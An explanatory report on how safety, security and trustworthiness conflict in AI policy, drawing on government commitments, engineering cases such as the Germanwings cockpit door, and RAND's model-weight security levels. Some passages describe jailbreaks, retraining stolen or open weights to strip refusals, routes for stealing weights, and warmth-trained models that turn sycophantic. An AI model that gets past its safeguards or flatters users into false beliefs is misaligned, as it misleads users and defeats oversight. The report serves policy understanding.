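# Conflicts between safety, security and trustworthiness in AI policy

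## What do safety, security and trustworthiness mean, and how did they become one phrase?

Safety, security and trustworthiness are aims that governments and technology companies set for artificial intelligence, and since 2023 they have often promised AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". The aims overlap a good deal, because a model that nobody can tamper with is less likely to hurt its users. But a step towards one aim can set back another. A company that restricts access to a model so that thieves cannot copy it also makes it harder for outsiders to check how the model behaves. How often such conflicts arise depends partly on what the three words mean, and people who work on AI disagree about that.

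### Safety and security

The simplest way to tell safety from security is by whether anyone intended the harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines a safe system as one that avoids causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. It defines a secure system as one that withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

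They illustrate the difference with a message *m* that Alice sends Bob over a noisy line. To catch accidental damage, Alice attaches a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public formula. Bob runs the same formula on the message he receives, and if his result differs from S, he knows that something went wrong on the way. This works well against noise because random errors rarely leave a message and a checksum that still match. But a forger, Eve, can rewrite the message and compute a new checksum that passes Bob's test. To prevent this, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still change the message, but she cannot produce the matching code without *k*.

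The analogy makes security seem a little more broadly useful than it is in AI. A message authentication code detects noise as well as tampering, but in AI the defence against attackers seldom prevents accidents too. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical system that protects its data well but is unsafe because of built-in biases. The reverse case is a self-driving car that behaves properly in ordinary traffic but is vulnerable to a hacker taking over the controls.

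*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security by what needs protecting. Safety work protects the outside world from the system, and security work protects the system from attackers. This usually gives the same answer as asking about intent, except in cases of misuse. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a convincing letter to a pensioner, and the chatbot writes it. The fraudster meant harm, and Lin and colleagues list deliberate misuse among security threats. But nobody broke into the chatbot or tricked it, and the victim is outside it, so this looks like a safety failure if we classify it by what needs protecting.

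Qi and colleagues discuss a related dispute over "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Sceptics argue that the bomb-making instructions people extract this way are too naive to be useful in practice, so they pose no real safety hazard. A security specialist can answer that the restriction was a property of the system and attackers broke it, which is a failure even if the instructions are useless.

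The definition by intent is useful but contested. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Lin and colleagues quote, defines safety broadly enough to include keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", and limits security to resisting cyberattacks and leaks. By contrast, Qi and colleagues found writers from the security profession who treat safety as a part of security. They also note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists safety and security as two separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, which makes trustworthiness the broader category that includes both, not a third item alongside them.

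"Security" has a further ambiguity, since it can mean cybersecurity or national security. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts from industry, government and civil society and had a smaller group score possible projects. Developing an agreed vocabulary ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness, so the confusion was evidently still causing problems in 2026.

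English has separate words for safety and security, but Chinese *ānquán* (安全), German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* each cover both. A translator who wants to keep the distinction has to add something to the sentence, and two governments can agree on a text about AI *ānquán* without settling whether they mean accidents, attacks or both.

In this report, safety means avoiding harm from an AI system's own failures, flaws or unintended behaviour. Security means protecting the system against people who deliberately attack, steal or subvert it. National security is a separate concept and is named in full. Misuse is flagged wherever an author counts it as a safety issue, because much of what governments call safety testing is testing for misuse.

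The policy texts also use some technical terms. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to try to stop a model from giving harmful help. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*The terminology of AI regulation*, by Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele, adopts John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust varies with the person and the stakes, and people reasonably ask more of a medical system than of a program that picks music. Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of whatever people rely on. A system or company is trustworthy if it deserves reliance,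 on grounds that others can check.

A company can easily be trusted without being trustworthy. In *AI and Trust* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier explains that people trust friends because of who they are, and trust strangers and services because laws and technical controls make their behaviour predictable. Because both are called trust, people confuse them and start treating companies as friends, and companies profit from the mistake. Schneier expects AI to make the confusion worse, because chatbots talk like people, confidently and in the user's own manner. They will also know a great deal about their users, who will often have no real alternative to relying on them. In his example, a chatbot might recommend an airline because the fare is good or because the airline paid the chatbot's maker, and the customer hears the same friendly advice in either case. Tone, familiarity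 and lack of choice all produce trust, but they are not evidence of how the system behaves.

Schneier is not quite consistent about the role of security. He writes that an AI system "just won't be trusted" without a guarantee that nobody has hacked it, but a little later he writes that people will trust such systems anyway. The second claim fits the rest of his argument better. For AI to be trustworthy, he mostly asks that people understand its behaviour, limits, training and biases. He also asks that it work in the user's interest and resist hacking, so he, like NIST, treats security as one part of trustworthiness.

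Even a company that behaves impeccably and has a good safety record is not yet trustworthy in this sense if others cannot check its behavior.

### The commitments and the order of 2023

The combined phrase entered American policy in July 2023, when seven companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the commitments, contains eight promises under three headings.

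| Heading | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Safety | (1) Red teaming, internal and external, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. (2) Sharing information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. |
| Security | (3) Protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders. (4) Rewarding outsiders who find and report weaknesses. |
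| Trust | (5) Watermarks or similar marks on AI-made audio and images. (6) Public reports on what models can do, where they fall short and what they are fit for. (7) Research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy. (8) Building AI for problems such as climate change and cancer. |

This sorting follows neither of the academic definitions. The drafters put testing for misuse under safety, along with sharing information about attempts to get round safeguards, even though such attempts are attacks. They put rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses under security, but their example of a weakness is "unsafe behaviors". The third heading is "Trust", although the title says *trustworthy* AI, and the drafters describe a duty to "earn the people's trust". Public reports do help others to check a model, but using AI against cancer, though worthwhile, gives nobody grounds for relying on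 a particular model. The introduction to the list uses another version of the phrase, "safe, secure, and transparent".

The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other models then on the market. Fortune (2023) pointed out that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies signed up that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Researchers have since scored the signatories on how well they kept their commitments.

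On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed executive order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The first of its eight principles is "Artificial Intelligence must be safe and secure." This principle covers evaluations before use, resistance to "misuse or dangerous modifications", and labels for AI-made content, which had been listed under trust three months earlier. No principle is explicitly about trustworthiness, though the one on civil rights ends with the conditions under which Americans can "trust AI". The order defines many terms, including "model weight" and "watermarking", but not safe, secure or trustworthy.

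The duties in the order were much more specific than its title. Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems". He also told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies building very large models. The initial threshold was more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of their red teaming. These reports went to the federal government, so only officials directly gained grounds for relying on the models.

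President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it along with 77 other orders and memoranda. A later order, published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of that month, required officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the revoked order.

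### The phrase abroad

By then the words had spread beyond Washington. On the day Biden signed his order, the European Commission (2023) published a voluntary code of conduct from the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies. *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the full text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, aims "to promote safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide". The code plainly borrows from the American commitments, since both texts call for testing of cyber capabilities and add, in identical words, that these "could also have useful defensive applications".

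The G7 governments, however, dropped the three headings and set out eleven actions in a single list. They asked developers to test their systems for risks "whether accidental or intentional", which covers both safety and security. They also asked developers to protect weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, and to publish reports on capabilities and limitations to increase accountability. They included watermarking without saying which of the three aims it serves.

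The phrase reached the United Nations in March 2024, with the General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). This resolution comes closest of all these texts to a definition, but it defines the three words together. They refer to non-military systems that are, among other things, "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respectful of human rights and privacy, and oriented towards sustainable development. Nothing in that list is about withstanding an attack, though later in the text the Assembly encourages states to invest in physical and system security and to let users and third parties report technical vulnerabilities. Much of the rest concerns poorer countries' access to the technology, which is very different from what the White House had meant by the phrase eight months before.

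The phrase has lasted longest at the UN. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) uses it to describe an August 2025 resolution that created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the United Nations made "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" one of the Dialogue's four themes. At the session on that theme in Geneva on 7 July 2026, speakers acknowledged that the phrase leaves much undecided. The co-chair from Costa Rica said that trust "cannot be declared through principles alone", according to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Her fellow co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, said that no single country, government, nonprofit or research institution could work out what safe, secure and trustworthy AI looks like.

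Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys told the session that his firm had got stuck on "transparency" when it tried to map one set of AI rules onto another. Under the international standard he had in mind, the word means that a model must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it means that a company must supply evidence such as system logs. Ahmed said the intent is much the same but the engineering work differs. If one fairly technical word causes that much trouble, "trustworthy" will cause more. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports four points of agreement that the co-chairs drew from the two days, and none of them includes the full phrase.

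Elsewhere the phrase has begun to change. In a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, governments called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, without the word "safe". Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, backed it, according to TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026). One missing word is weak evidence of a change in policy, but by then Britain and the United States had also taken "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes. Critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public, as the Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports, and its signatories pointed only to voluntary initiatives.

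### Why drafters join the three

There are decent reasons for combining the words, and the best is that the phrase covers more than either word alone. Naming both aims prevents a misunderstanding that Qi and colleagues imagine, in which academics campaign for "AI safety" rules and include security in the term without saying so, but the officials who write the rules read safety narrowly and leave security out.

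Broad words also help to build a coalition. The 2024 resolution stresses "the urgency of achieving global consensus", and its wording succeeded in that respect. UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* records that the United States led the draft, more than 120 other states backed it, and it passed without a vote. A government worried about weapons and one worried about discrimination could both find their concern in the wording. If the resolution had defined each of the three terms precisely, it would probably have had fewer backers.

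Brevity is another reason for the single phrase, since a title has room for only a few adjectives. Even Lin and colleagues, who want the terms kept apart, accept that a broad use of "safety" can serve public discussion and high-level policy. They object to carrying that broad use into detailed work, where accidents and attacks call for different tools and expertise.

The combined phrase gives no order of priority among safety, security and trustworthiness, and the July 2023 commitments needed one almost at once. Under "Trust", the companies promised to publish the safety evaluations of their new models, but the White House text includes dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". It does not specify who judges what is responsible.

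## When do the three aims support each other, and when do they conflict?

Engineers of railways, pipelines and power stations had to reconcile safety with security long before AI companies did. They recognise four relations between the two: one aim can depend on the other, they can reinforce each other, they can conflict, or they can be independent. Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (industrial control systems), credit this list to *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP* (Pietre-Cambacedes and Bouissou, 2010). BDMP is a way of drawing how failures and attacks spread through a plant. *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes, Bouissou and colleagues, 2015) reviews the methods that treat both aims together. Kriaa's thesis, *Joint Safety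 and Security Modeling for Risk Assessment in Cyber Physical Systems* (2016), gives the fullest definitions.

### The four relations

Dependence means that one aim can be met only if the other is. Railway signals keep trains apart only if nobody has tampered with the sensor data. Lin and colleagues give an AI equivalent, a self-driving car that an attacker could hack and crash. They add that dependence can run the other way, since propagandists can exploit a model's predictable biases. In Kriaa's example of security depending on safety, safety alarms take priority on the operators' screens after an accident, and the operators may miss the signs of an intruder. This looks more like a conflict than a dependence, and the two are often hard to separate in practice.

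Two aims reinforce each other when one measure serves both. A message authentication code, for example, detects deliberate tampering and can also replace a checksum in detecting accidental errors. In AI, techniques that make a model more robust in general can help against both odd inputs that arise by chance and inputs that an attacker has designed.

The standard example of conflict is the exit door of a restricted building. The safety engineer wants it unlocked in case of fire, and the security engineer wants it locked against intruders. Kriaa repeats a case about a European luxury car that thieves stole surprisingly often. Its designers had made the doors unlock if the car rolled over, which the car detected by the weight on its roof, so a thief could unlock it by jumping on the roof.

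Lin and colleagues describe two conflicts between the aims in AI. Making a model's workings more transparent helps people debug it and judge whether to rely on it, but may also show attackers its weaknesses. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs meant to fool it, can make the model less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs.

A measure that serves one aim can have no effect on another, which is easy to overlook. A backup computer identical to the main one helps if the main one breaks down, but it does nothing against an attacker, because both machines have the same weaknesses. Stronger encryption would do nothing about the biases of the medical system that Lin and colleagues describe. Kriaa thinks such cases are worth identifying because people too readily assume that a safety assessment will "naturally" pick up the security risks, or that a security assessment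 will pick up the safety risks.

These relations hold between particular measures, so safety and security can support each other in one part of a system and conflict in another. The relations can also change over time. Lin and colleagues describe a cycle in which an attacker exploits a safety flaw, the developer patches it, and the patch creates a new vulnerability.

### The case for treating them as one goal

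Model theft provides the best argument that the aims support each other. Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the filters and monitoring on the developer's own servers do not cover the stolen copy. Even careful safety work by the developer then protects nobody from that copy. Qi and colleagues describe the general pattern as a causal chain in which an attacker breaks some property of the system, the system behaves abnormally, and people outside it get hurt. A security failure thus leads to a safety failure, so safety often depends on security.

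Trustworthiness depends on security in much the same way. An outside evaluator's report covers the model the evaluator tested. If someone could have altered the model since then, the report gives users little reason to rely on the version they use.

I find nothing wrong with this argument as far as it goes, but it is easy to draw too much from it.

Security can be necessary for safety, but not every security measure makes a system safer. Good protection of a model's weights preserves the model's existing behavior, including its flaws. If that protection also keeps out the people who would have found the flaws, the model may end up less safe.

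### The cockpit door

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) also uses the exit door example to compare fourteen ways of modelling safety and security together. Suppose a fire has probability *f*, an attempted burglary has probability *b*, and the door is locked a fraction *p* of the time, independently of both. The chance of a fire with people locked in is *f* × *p*, and the chance of an attempted burglary with the door unlocked is *b* × (1 − *p*). The two aims conflict because any increase in *p* lowers the burglary risk and raises the fire risk.

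But the formula assumes that the door is either locked for everyone or open for everyone. A push bar that works only from the inside removes the problem, because the people fleeing the fire are inside and the burglar is outside. Aircraft designers tried a more elaborate version after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the official report by the French air accident investigators, the BEA, examines its failure.

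After the attacks, an American government team concluded that stronger cockpit doors were urgently needed and that the safety risks they brought were small by comparison. International rules came to require doors that resist gunfire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry, and that either pilot can lock from their seat. The rule-makers also considered safety, for example by requiring a way in from the cabin in case both pilots fell unconscious.

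On the Airbus A320 that Germanwings flew, the solution was a keypad outside the door and a three-position switch inside. To enter, a crew member typed a normal code, which sounded a buzzer for one second, and a pilot then unlocked the door. If nobody responded, the crew member could type an emergency code. The buzzer then sounded for 15 seconds, and if the pilots still did nothing, the door unlocked for five seconds. A pilot who moved the switch to LOCK during those 15 seconds kept the door shut and disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could repeat this as often as necessary. The design therefore let colleagues reach an unconscious pilot and let a conscious one keep a hijacker out, but it assumed that the conscious pilot did not intend to harm the passengers.

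On 24 March 2015, the captain of a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. Within 30 seconds the co-pilot, now alone, changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. The entry buzzer sounded about four minutes after the captain left. The cockpit recorder then picked up knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, in the last two minutes, what sounded like violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside a little over ten minutes after the co-pilot set the descent, killing all 150 people on board.

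The BEA concluded that the requirements meant to keep intruders out had made it impossible to get into the cockpit in time. Regulators had assumed the threat would come from outside and had not fully considered one from within. The investigators wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." There had been a warning in November 2013, when a captain alone in the cockpit of a LAM airliner flew it into the ground in Namibia while someone knocked at the door, killing 33 people.

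Another case in the report suggests that a pilot should not always be able to get back into the cockpit. In March 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent during a flight, left the cockpit and then tried to use his code to return. A door that always opened for the captain could have led to disaster. The first officer had passengers restrain him and landed safely with the help of an off-duty captain.

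BEA considered fingerprint locks, a key for a pilot leaving the cockpit, and moving the reinforced door back so that the lavatory was inside the protected area. It found that these designs either weakened security or cost more while adding little or no security. It judged attacks in flight to be the greater threat, so it recommended no change to the door. But moving the door does not obviously weaken security. The drawback the investigators name is the loss of a passenger lavatory, so at least part of this conflict was between safety and money.

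Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended keeping two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. This rule made it more likely that someone could open the door, but it also put another person in the most protected part of the aircraft. BEA thought the rule helpful but incomplete, because in some earlier crashes a second pilot had been present and had fought for the controls.

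The investigators' eleven recommendations dealt mostly with pilots' health, where safety and trust conflicted. The co-pilot's doctors had kept his illness confidential. Confidentiality lets dangerous pilots go unreported, but it also makes patients willing to talk to doctors, and a pilot who expects to lose his licence may avoid them altogether. The investigators recommended clearer rules on when doctors may warn the authorities, along with peer support and protection against lost income. These measures give a sick pilot less to lose by being honest, so safety and trust can improve together.

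### Conflicts inside a model

Similar side effects can arise within a single AI model, because training that improves one property may alter others. Aaron Li, Satyapriya Krishna and Himabindu Lakkaraju tested this in *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

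The researchers trained four open-weight models, with up to about seven billion parameters, on a public collection of such preferences and compared five aspects of their trustworthiness before and after. On average, performance on questions of everyday ethics improved by 31%, but stereotypical bias rose by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25%, and leakage of private information rose by 12%. Toxicity hardly changed.

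These are relative changes in models that were small even when the study appeared, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the leading chatbots of 2026. They also do not prove that ethics and truthfulness are incompatible. The preference data were general, and a model can easily drift on a property that its training did not target. Better data might improve both. But the experiment does show that developers cannot assume that training for one desirable property will improve the others.

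A later experiment found a conflict between trust and trustworthiness. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five models to answer more warmly. On tasks where mistakes matter, the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the users sounded sad. Warmth leads people to treat a chatbot as a friend, so the training probably made the models easier to trust while making them less trustworthy. Their scores on standard benchmarks held up, so a company looking only at those would have missed the problem.

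### What a single score hides

Combining several aims into one score can hide a conflict completely. Consider three invented policies, each marked out of ten on the three aims.

| Policy | Safety | Security | Trustworthiness | Total | Total with safety doubled | Total with trustworthiness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 | 30 | 24 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 28 | 28 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 26 | 28 |

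Policy A might be a company that tests thoroughly and guards its model closely but lets nobody outside check its work. It ties with the other policies when all three aims count equally, but comes first if safety counts double and last if trustworthiness does. The ranking changes only because the weights do, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell that somebody chose them.

A minimum score, by contrast, stops a high mark on one aim from making up for a low mark on another. If every aim must score at least 6, only B passes. The result still depends on the minimum chosen, since C also passes at 5 and nothing passes at 8. A minimum of 6 would also reject a policy scoring 10, 10 and 5 but accept one scoring 6 on everything, which many people would think perverse.

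Engineers have run into the same difficulty. One of the fourteen methods that Kolb and colleagues reviewed puts failures and attacks into a single diagram without distinguishing them. This is convenient because existing software can analyse the diagram, and a plant manager may not much care whether a fault or a hacker stopped the plant. But nobody can use it to study trade-offs between safety and security. None of the fourteen methods had introduced a new measure of how the two affect each other.

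Li and Hankin, whose method is not among the fourteen, keep two scores. They list conditions that count as safe and conditions that count as unsafe, and define a system's safety degree as

Δₐ = *a* − *ã*,

where *a* is the number of safe conditions that the system meets and *ã* the number of unsafe ones. They calculate a security degree in the same way from separate lists. If a change raises one score without lowering the other, it counts as reinforcement. If one score rises while the other falls, there is a conflict.

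They apply this to an imaginary pipeline whose pump and valve must shut down when a sensor detects abnormal pressure. In one scenario, a security patch accidentally blocks a connection that the emergency shutdown needs. A combined score could show a small improvement or no change, while separate scores show that security improved and safety got worse. The method is crude in that it counts every condition equally, whether breaking it would cause a nuisance or an explosion.

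NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists characteristics of trustworthy AI and acknowledges that they can conflict. It warns that dealing with them one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, because "tradeoffs are usually involved". For example, making a model easier to interpret can reduce privacy, and making it more accurate can make it harder to interpret. NIST says that analysis can show how large a tradeoff is, but that the decision depends on the values at stake in the particular setting, and that organisations should make it transparently and be able to justify it. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the hard part, making that decision, to the framework's users.

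### Three tests for a claimed conflict

When a company or government says that it must give up some of one aim to get more of another, we can test the claim by looking for an option that improves one aim without weakening the other. The luxury car needed only a better way of detecting a rollover, and a push bar resolves the conflict for many exit doors. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* recommends drawing on a principle that both professions share, defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that no single layer has to do everything. The cockpit door was harder, because the same switch that keeps out a hijacker, or a captain who has lost his mind, also keeps out a captain trying to save the aircraft. But people who call a conflict unavoidable have often considered only one component, and even in this case some of the best remedies were changes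 to something other than the door.

When these aims conflict, the loss can fall on someone other than the party making the decision. Kolb and colleagues mention the passwords that protect patients' medical data but get in the way during emergencies. The hospital avoids a leak, while the harm falls on the patient whose doctor cannot open the file. Similarly, an AI company that turns away outside evaluators keeps its secrets, but its users bear most of the risk from any problems the evaluators would have found. People tend to underrate losses that fall on someone else, so the company should not be the only judge of its decision, even if that decision may be right.

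A company may cite security to protect commercial secrets. Security usually depends on keeping only a few specific things secret. A message authentication code is secure even if everyone knows how it works, as long as the key stays private. Similarly, BEA described the cockpit lock in detail, including the 15-second delay and the five-minute lockout, without giving the codes that opened it. A company that cites security should be able to explain which attacker would benefit from the information, how they would use it, and why an evaluator bound to confidentiality could not see it. If it cannot, and especially if it already shows the same material to investors or large customers, it is probably protecting its business. That can be a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it is a much weaker reason than security for refusing a safety check.

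## What does keeping model weights and outputs secret protect, and what does it cost?

Companies can justify secrecy about model weights more easily than most other secrecy, because it is clear who would benefit from a leak. A leading model's weights are the product of enormous amounts of computing, data and research. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the stolen weights of such a model, a thief would need only computers to run it on, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, and a description of the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

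The thief can also use the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly two, that had already leaked. Both leaks came through outsiders with legitimate access. In 2023 Meta was giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers when a copy appeared on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral blamed a leak on an employee of one of its early customers. So developers have some reason to be nervous about sharing weights, even with well-meaning people.

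### RAND's security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Attackers can run unauthorised code, use stolen logins, break the access controls, or avoid the main defences by finding a less protected copy. They can also exploit weaknesses specific to AI, eavesdrop on isolated networks, break into buildings, compromise suppliers, or bribe and blackmail staff. The methods range from a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer to a military takeover of the site. A strong defence against one group does little against another. For example, encryption won't stop a bribed engineer who is allowed to read the files.

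RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, software updates, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
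| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

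The hardware limit at level 4 works because weights are very large. If a model takes up two terabytes and its servers can send out only one megabyte a second, copying the whole model would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit might not bother ordinary users much, because a megabyte holds well over 100,000 words of text. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

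The higher security levels are far less convenient and start to conflict with outside checking. RAND's measures for level 4 include "preventing third-party access" and putting leak prevention ahead of the organisation's other goals. A company that took that priority literally would have to put leak prevention ahead of safety research too. Some experts said that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, which would leave little room for outside evaluators. Others thought this reduction unnecessary or unjustified.

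RAND's security levels still require some outside scrutiny. Level 2 requires outside security reviews, and level 3 requires an elite external team to try to break in, with access to the system's design and code. RAND also thinks that better interfaces can ease the conflict over how many people have access, because people who need to work with a model seldom need to read its weights. Secure computing hardware may eventually let auditors examine a model without reading its weights, too. The levels therefore rule out loosely controlled access to the weights much more clearly than they rule out outside scrutiny.

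Level 5 security was impossible in 2024, according to RAND, and companies are still far from it, although many have published policies that cover securing weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such measures in 11 company policies and thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, but stressed that no company had said so publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts them at roughly level 3. It also describes how, that April, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. The weak point was again an outsider with permission, although using a model gives a group much less than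 holding its weights would.

The latest assessment is no better. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from 4 December, in which two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, good enough to keep out criminals but not skilled government hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had conceded that sophisticated insiders, and states combining several unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its safeguards. It added that no other leading developer did better.

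Anthropic's objection is fair, but it also shows why outsiders find it hard to judge a company's security. Reviewers without access may get it wrong, and only the company's employees have full access. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is over 100 pages long, and about two of those pages cover the security of its weights. Some brevity makes sense because a detailed account would help someone trying to steal the weights, but it leaves readers with little to check.

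### What outsiders can do only with the weights

Most people use leading models through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the company's servers. Outsiders can learn a lot about a model that way, but they need its weights for some kinds of checks.

| Aim | With the weights | Through a company's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how the model reaches an answer | Read and alter the internal calculations | See the answer, and sometimes word probabilities or a summary of the reasoning |
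| Retrain the model | Use any data, for example to bring out hidden abilities | Use only the retraining services that the company sells, under its rules |
| Reproduce a result | Run the same model with the same settings | Repeat the request, without knowing whether the company has changed its filters or hidden instructions |
| Keep a fixed version | Store it for as long as they like | Use it until the company updates or withdraws it |

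When outsiders lose access to a particular version of a model, they can no longer check earlier findings about it. If a researcher reports that a model gives dangerous medical advice and the company has since replaced the model, nobody outside the company can tell whether it fixed the problem or the problem never existed.

However, the public uses the model together with the company's filters and monitoring, which a researcher can test through the interface but not with the weights alone. The interface may therefore be better for judging whether a chatbot is safe to use today, but the weights are much better for judging what the model could do after a theft or why it misbehaves.

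An outside evaluator can experiment on a model without having a copy of its weights. The company can run the evaluator's experiments on its own computers and send back the results. But the evaluator then needs the company's permission and has to trust that the company ran the experiments properly.

### Publishing the weights

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone can do everything in the middle column of the table with these models, and run them without sending private data to the developer. But the developer cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish weights, although governments can still apply controls at other points.

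Publishing a model's weights does not let outsiders inspect it fully. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the whole training procedure. Someone with only the weights cannot see what the model was trained on, and the model may behave maliciously if its developer was untrustworthy. This worries the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which found that American firms already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how those models behave.

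Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, just as someone who stole it could, by running it without the filters and retraining it until it stops refusing requests.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text about biological threats out of a model's original training data so that the model never learned the material, instead of teaching it to refuse questions on the subject. Their models, with 6.9 billion parameters, withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about such threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a person or search tool put it in the prompt.

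OpenAI took the opposite approach with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model already on the market, and was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. This is a sensible way to test a model before publishing it, but gpt-oss passed because it was not very capable, and the test will be harder to pass as open models improve. Rescorla thinks the safeguards no longer matter much for sophisticated users, because open models without constraints are already powerful enough for many kinds of attack.

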